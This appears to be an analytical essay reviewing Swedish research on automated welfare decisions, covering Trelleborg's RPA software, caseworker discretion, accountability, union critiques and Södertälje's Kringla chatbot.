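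In its 2023 guide, the union SSR answers the question of whether it is against algorithms with "No, on the contrary", and writes that technical solutions could greatly help the public sector and improve working conditions. But it is critical of the 2022 law because it thinks the rules on how to automate are inadequate. It wants a human to be responsible for every decision, an ombudsman for algorithms that people can turn to, and a national model for explaining automated decisions so that each municipality does not have to invent its own.

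The guide also tells union representatives what they can do locally. Introducing an algorithm for a central task is an important change to the workplace, so the employer must negotiate with the union before deciding on it, though the union cannot veto the decision. The guide advises representatives to ask how many jobs the employer plans to cut, who will be responsible for the decisions, and whether staffing will stay the same if caseworkers are supposed to get more time for the work they trained for.

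SSR doubts that having a caseworker sign a decision solves much. The caseworker answers for the decision even if software proposed it, so the guide says that decision support and automated decisions differ less in practice than people may think. In *Algorithmic Rule*, a book SSR published with a European think tank, Vinge and Fjaestad (2025) go further and call the difference "non-substantive". They argue that people tend to trust what machines produce, and that individual employees often find it difficult or even impossible to reject a proposal. They would welcome more technical training for staff and citizens, but say it cannot replace systems that an authority can explain.

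If Vinge and Fjaestad are right, the old ban on automated decisions protected applicants less than it seemed to, and the municipalities that used RPA only as decision support in 2019 would have been only slightly safer than Trelleborg. But their argument depends on how often caseworkers reject a proposal, and they give no figures for this in their introduction. A caseworker with two minutes for each case and no idea how the program works will probably accept nearly every proposal, while one who knows the family has a real chance of stopping a bad refusal.

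Their argument could also be used to justify letting the software decide, which SSR would dislike. If human approval makes no practical difference, a municipality might as well save the caseworker's time. SSR answers that employees must be able to understand a proposed decision well enough to stand behind it. Caseworkers would therefore need to know what makes the software refuse an application, which Vinge was still trying to find out from Trelleborg in 2020.

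## What Kaun concludes about accountability and professional judgment

*Suing the Algorithm*, Kaun's 2021 article on the two disputes over Trelleborg's software, describes how the parties disagreed about what the software was. The municipality called it decision support, and its staff and the press also called it a robot. The journalist Fredrik Ramel saw it as code, while Simon Vinge of the union SSR saw it as a decision process that anyone should be able to follow. Both men treated what they requested as a public record.

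According to Kaun, the description people come to accept affects how much caseworkers may use their own judgment, whether residents can make informed choices and appeal, and what the public can learn about how the municipality makes decisions.

Kaun's argument is strongest on public access, because Trelleborg had to release the code once the appeal court treated it as a public record. It also holds for the legal dispute, because until July 2022 municipalities could lawfully use automation only to support decisions.

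Kaun is less convincing on appeals. Applicants had the same right to appeal a refusal whatever the software was called. The label could still affect their chances, since someone who doesn't know that software compared two figures will not think to challenge the comparison.

### The robot called Ernst

Kaun uses Robert Willim's term *mundanization* to explain how people arrive at a description of a complex technology. They cannot keep every part of it in mind while they use it, so they settle on a simple idea of it and ignore the rest. She combines this with Sheila Jasanoff's concept of *socio-technical imaginaries*, which are visions of a desirable future believed to be achievable through science and technology. A group shares these visions, institutions support them and people act them out in public. Trelleborg put its vision in a 2019 email signature image, promising that the municipality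 would take care of citizens while robots took care of the processing.

A civil servant told Kaun in October 2018 that the working group had found it hard to relate to an algorithm, so they drew it as a figure on a large sheet of paper, each person adding a part. The head of administration at the time named the figure Ernst, and the press picked up the name. By the time of the interview, the staff had stopped using it. The project leader said that there was no physical robot and that they had taught themselves to say "automated handling", although they still sometimes talked about getting a report from the robot.

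The name "Ernst" made the software easier to talk about by leaving out nearly everything about it, including the rules and the data. The term "automated handling" also leaves things out. It sounds like filing, so a resident could easily miss that the handling ends in a decision about money. In 2020, the municipality's web page for applicants still described a robot that did every task the same way a caseworker would. That is misleading, because a caseworker can notice things that nobody has written a rule for.

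The term "mundanization" fits all of this well, but it also fits almost any simplified account of a machine, harmless or not. The drawing of Ernst probably did no harm, but calling software "decision support" when it issues decisions could mislead a resident or a court.

### Who answers for a decision

The project leader's defence was that officials judged availability for work and were responsible for every case. This relies on what Kaun calls a broad definition of decision support, under which software can make parts of the decision on its own as long as an official has overall responsibility. Kaun presents this as one of several definitions and does not say directly whether it is right, but she herself describes the decisions as fully automated.

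The earlier invented example shows why naming an official is not enough. The woman who lived alone should have received 8,300 kronor in April. Suppose a calculation error subtracts her wages twice and she gets 6,200. The civil servant named on her case may never have seen the April decision and would probably first hear of it when the woman complained.

That civil servant could then correct the sum, which is useful. But being named on the file doesn't guarantee that they will see the decision before it goes out, which they must do to prevent a mistake, or that they will know how the software reached it, which they must know to defend it.

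Kaun and Velkova warned in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* in 2019 that citizens could not tell who had made a decision. Trelleborg's staff unintentionally gave this warning some support when they told Kaun, as reassurance, that residents often did not realise the municipality had automated part of the work and noticed only that decisions came faster. Someone who believes that a caseworker has considered her situation may accept a refusal that she would have questioned if she had known that software compared two forms.

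Public authorities were not always sure what they had automated either. Kaun and Taranu (2020) report in *Automating Society Report 2020* that in November 2019 they asked 321 state agencies and supporting units whether they used automated decision-making and for what. By the end of the month, 213 had replied and 84 had not, and Kaun and Taranu could not reach the remaining 24. Only 15 agencies, or 7% of those that replied, reported any automation.

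The request was fairly precise. Kaun later showed in a presentation that it covered automated decisions that directly affected a person and used data about that person, and that it expressly included RPA. Several agencies still wrote back to ask what the term meant. Some counted only RPA, while others included algorithms in the social media tools they used for communication. The figure of 15 is therefore the number of agencies that recognised their own systems in the question, and the true number could be higher or lower. The survey did not include municipalities.

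The Public Employment Service, a state agency, provides a clearer example of software limiting what staff can do. The agency gives financial support to companies that hire long-term unemployed people. Software checks each company's finances and rates it green for eligible, yellow for a manual check or red for not eligible. An interviewee told Kaun and Taranu that caseworkers had limited opportunities to challenge the rating. This is one person's account and concerns companies, but it is more direct evidence about discretion than anything in Kaun's article on Trelleborg.

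### The limits of her evidence on discretion

For *Suing the Algorithm*, Kaun interviewed Vinge, as well as the project leader and one civil servant in Trelleborg, both on 17 October 2018. The civil servant was very proud to be part of the development and to be first in Sweden. Kaun also read the court's ruling, the union's correspondence with the Ombudsman and the municipality, opinion pieces, news reports and an evaluation of the project to spread the model. She reports no interviews with caseworkers who had resigned in Kungsbacka or with people receiving assistance.

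The Trelleborg interviews took place about a year before Ramel asked for the code, so they also cannot show whether the disputes changed how the municipality's staff thought about the software. This is a real gap in an article about how people negotiate the meaning of a technology.

Kaun learned that before the programming began, Trelleborg municipality filmed and interviewed civil servants and invited them to workshops. The project leader said this was partly to make them feel that they were participating. Residents took no part in the development.

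Kaun says that discretion depends on which definition prevails, but she does not measure it. That is reasonable in an article about definitions, but it means the article is not evidence that automation reduced caseworkers' discretion. Ranerup and Henriksen (2019) came somewhat closer to measuring it in *Value Positions Viewed through the Lens of Automated Decision-making*, their own study of Trelleborg. They found a tension between professional knowledge and automated treatment, and another between citizens' trust and the lack of transparency.

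### Where the discretion goes

The usual theory of how automation affects discretion starts with Michael Lipsky, who wrote in 1980 about "street-level bureaucrats" such as social workers and police officers. The law can't foresee every case, so these employees have to use their judgment, and their many small decisions become the policy that people experience in practice. In 2002 Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that computers were changing this. Officials first became "screen-level" bureaucrats who followed the steps on a screen. In a "system-level" bureaucracy, the people who design the software make the important choices.

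In the invented example, the software accepts changes of up to 100 kronor from the month before. A caseworker would otherwise decide each time whether to ask about a small change. Now someone sets one limit for all applicants in advance, which is still a use of discretion, but by a person who never meets them. If that person raises the limit to 500 kronor, fewer applicants have to explain themselves and more mistakes go through.

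Svensson describes how developers set such rules in Swedish municipalities. They usually watched, recorded and interviewed caseworkers, mapped each step of their work and turned the steps into rules. They then checked the rules against municipal guidelines and binding regulations, sometimes with the municipality's lawyer. Caseworkers therefore had some influence on the rules, and the software kept whatever values were built into the manual routine. Discretion moved partly to programmers and managers, and partly to the few caseworkers whose habits the developers copied.

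Svensson based this on 26 interviews in 2019 with politicians, managers, project leaders and caseworkers in ten municipalities, some with automation and some without. Most of the caseworkers had helped to develop the new systems, so they were more likely than their colleagues to approve of them. Some managers also said that those who disliked the new way of working had left over time. If the unhappiest caseworkers had already gone, as in Kungsbacka, interviews with those who remained would overstate how popular automation had been.

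Even so, they described concrete benefits. Applicants could follow their case online instead of phoning to ask whether their papers had arrived or when the money would come. Caseworkers could work without interruption and handle more cases, twice as many in a few municipalities, and decisions came much sooner. Much of this came from the online application rather than the robot.

Svensson also thinks a robot very likely applies the rules more equally than people do, but she distinguishes this from reaching the right decision for the individual. Under the Social Services Act, two people with the same income and expenses can lawfully receive different decisions because their situations differ, so software that treats them alike may be wrong about one of them.

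Other caseworkers told her their job had become more bureaucratic, with fewer meetings. They worried that social problems would disappear behind financial ones, and that they would lose the skills to help a family facing eviction. In some municipalities, managers had left vacancies unfilled, or the social work meant to fill the saved time had stalled. Where managers had set clear goals, caseworkers said they could finally talk in meetings about something other than money. Svensson (2019), in *Automatisering*, concluded that robots could make the work more efficient but could also erode social work itself.

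Svensson's interviews also revealed a practical problem with control. If an applicant enters a wrong figure that the software can still process, the payment is wrong and only a spot check will reveal it. Some caseworkers found this hard to accept and kept asking for receipts and bank statements. Svensson concluded that automation works well only if caseworkers trust both the software and the applicants, which would restore some of the trust in the individual behind the original Social Services Act of 1980. Kaun and Taranu summarise her report almost the other way round, writing that the new technical solutions emphasise control. Svensson does describe growing control, but she attributes it to increasingly detailed rules and says that automation requires people to give up some of it.

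Later interviews were more favourable to automation. *Digital automatisering i kommunal socialtjänst* (Svensson, 2023) covers five municipalities that had used RPA for one to five years. Svensson and her colleagues interviewed politicians, managers and caseworkers there in 2020 and again in 2022. Caseworkers felt more secure in using their discretion, met clients more often and handled more cases. They also had new administrative tasks, and the software still could not process every case. The municipalities had wanted to become more efficient, but it was doubtful whether they had, because the technology itself took so many resources.

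In *The Role of Discretion from the Perspective of Social Work Professionalism*, Svensson and Ranerup also report, from interviews and policy documents in five municipalities, that automation can free time for meetings and make discretion feel more secure. This is evidence against the idea that automation simply takes judgment away from caseworkers, but caseworkers can feel more secure without having more room to judge. They may feel surer because the software has settled the awkward questions or because they now have time to think about them, and these two situations would affect applicants very differently. Svensson and Ranerup want future studies of discretion to include clients.

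Comparing municipalities helps to separate these possibilities. *Automated decision-making, discretion and public values* (Ranerup and Svensson, 2023) is a case study of two. Another group of researchers interviewed 17 managers and other staff in 2021 in two small municipalities they called Västerby and Sydstad. Both wanted to save time, but they used the time differently.

In Västerby, the software proposed decisions and caseworkers concentrated on money. New applicants ideally met a job coach within a day and did not meet the caseworker. One caseworker said each of them handled 150 to 170 households, compared with perhaps 30 elsewhere. Some caseworkers who had wanted to work more closely with people had left. The job coaches had what one called "luxury time" with clients, because they did not have to discuss the clients' finances. Discretion had therefore moved to the job coaches, other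 employees who met the same clients, which the theory about software designers does not predict.

Sydstad's robot did little more than copy applications into the case system, and a caseworker there said it had made no difference. Staff saved time mainly because they had stopped routinely asking for all the documents. Managers wanted caseworkers to spend 30% of their time with clients and to meet each client every month. One caseworker felt controlled by this and would have preferred to see some clients every third month and keep in touch by email. In this case the managers' target limited professional judgment, and a municipality could set the same target without any software.

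These interviews don't show whether applicants received different decisions. Stranz, Germundsson and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd*, using 800 cases from four medium-sized municipalities, half from before RPA was introduced and half from after. Assessments were far less generous afterwards, but they found no significant relationship between RPA and whether applicants received assistance. Both findings can be true if something else changed over the same period, such as the guidelines or what people applied for.

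The fall in generosity was especially clear for costs outside the national standard, which sets fixed amounts for ordinary living expenses. Applications for these costs probably depend most on individual judgment and suit software least, so the robot is less likely to have been directly responsible. But Stranz and colleagues compared different cases from before and after, without following the same applicants, so they could not rule out an indirect effect through the way offices reorganised their work.

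### The chatbot in Södertälje

Kaun has since moved from studying automated decisions to studying what happens when a resident asks for help. In a chapter of *Algorithmic Rule*, she and Maris Männiste describe Kringla, a chatbot in Södertälje, south-west of Stockholm. Kringla matches a question to an answer that municipal staff have written in advance, often with a link to a web page or form. It cannot look at anyone's own case, and when someone asks why it is called Kringla, it replies that it does not understand. The municipality presents it as AI, although the software does not use machine learning.

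Kaun and Männiste argue that chatbots like this shift work onto residents. Caseworkers used to help people find out which category their problem belonged to, but chatbot users have to know the right keyword and whether the municipality or a state agency handles the matter. A man who has lost his job and can't pay his rent may need social assistance, unemployment benefit or debt advice, and working out which is much of his problem.

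The work of the staff changes too. According to Kaun and Männiste, they spend less time explaining procedures and how the municipality makes decisions, and more time explaining how to use digital services. Public employees thereby exchange knowledge of the administration for narrower technical knowledge. Svensson's caseworkers similarly worried that they would lose their skills while looking after digital systems, although the people in Södertälje's contact centre are service staff and do not decide applications.

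Kringla alone probably didn't cause much of this. The chatbot has about 200 conversations a month, while contact centre staff handle 1,800 emails and 7,500 phone calls, so it accounts for about 2% of these contacts. It is useful outside normal working hours, when around 30% of its conversations take place, but that is only about 60 a month.

Perhaps more importantly, the municipality expected the chatbot to save time, so it standardised the contact centre staff's duties and gave them administrative work from other departments, such as archiving and handling incoming documents. A chatbot with so few users could hardly have freed enough time for that. In interviews, the staff stressed better access for residents and avoided discussing cuts or efficiency targets. Kaun and Männiste suspect that the most important result may be the municipality's image as modern and forward-looking.

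Kaun proposes that public authorities start from people's lives instead of looking for problems that a technology might solve. They should first ask what people need and find meaningful, then how digital systems could support it in ways people can understand and use. Residents would have a larger part in developing the systems and know more about the data authorities collect for automated decisions. She also wants public bodies to own and develop the systems so that they depend less on large technology companies.

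The proposal is general, and Kaun does not say how a municipality should choose which residents to involve or what to do when they disagree. In Trelleborg, it would have meant inviting social assistance recipients to the workshops where the staff drew Ernst. The recipients could have told the municipality which changes in their lives the monthly form did not capture.
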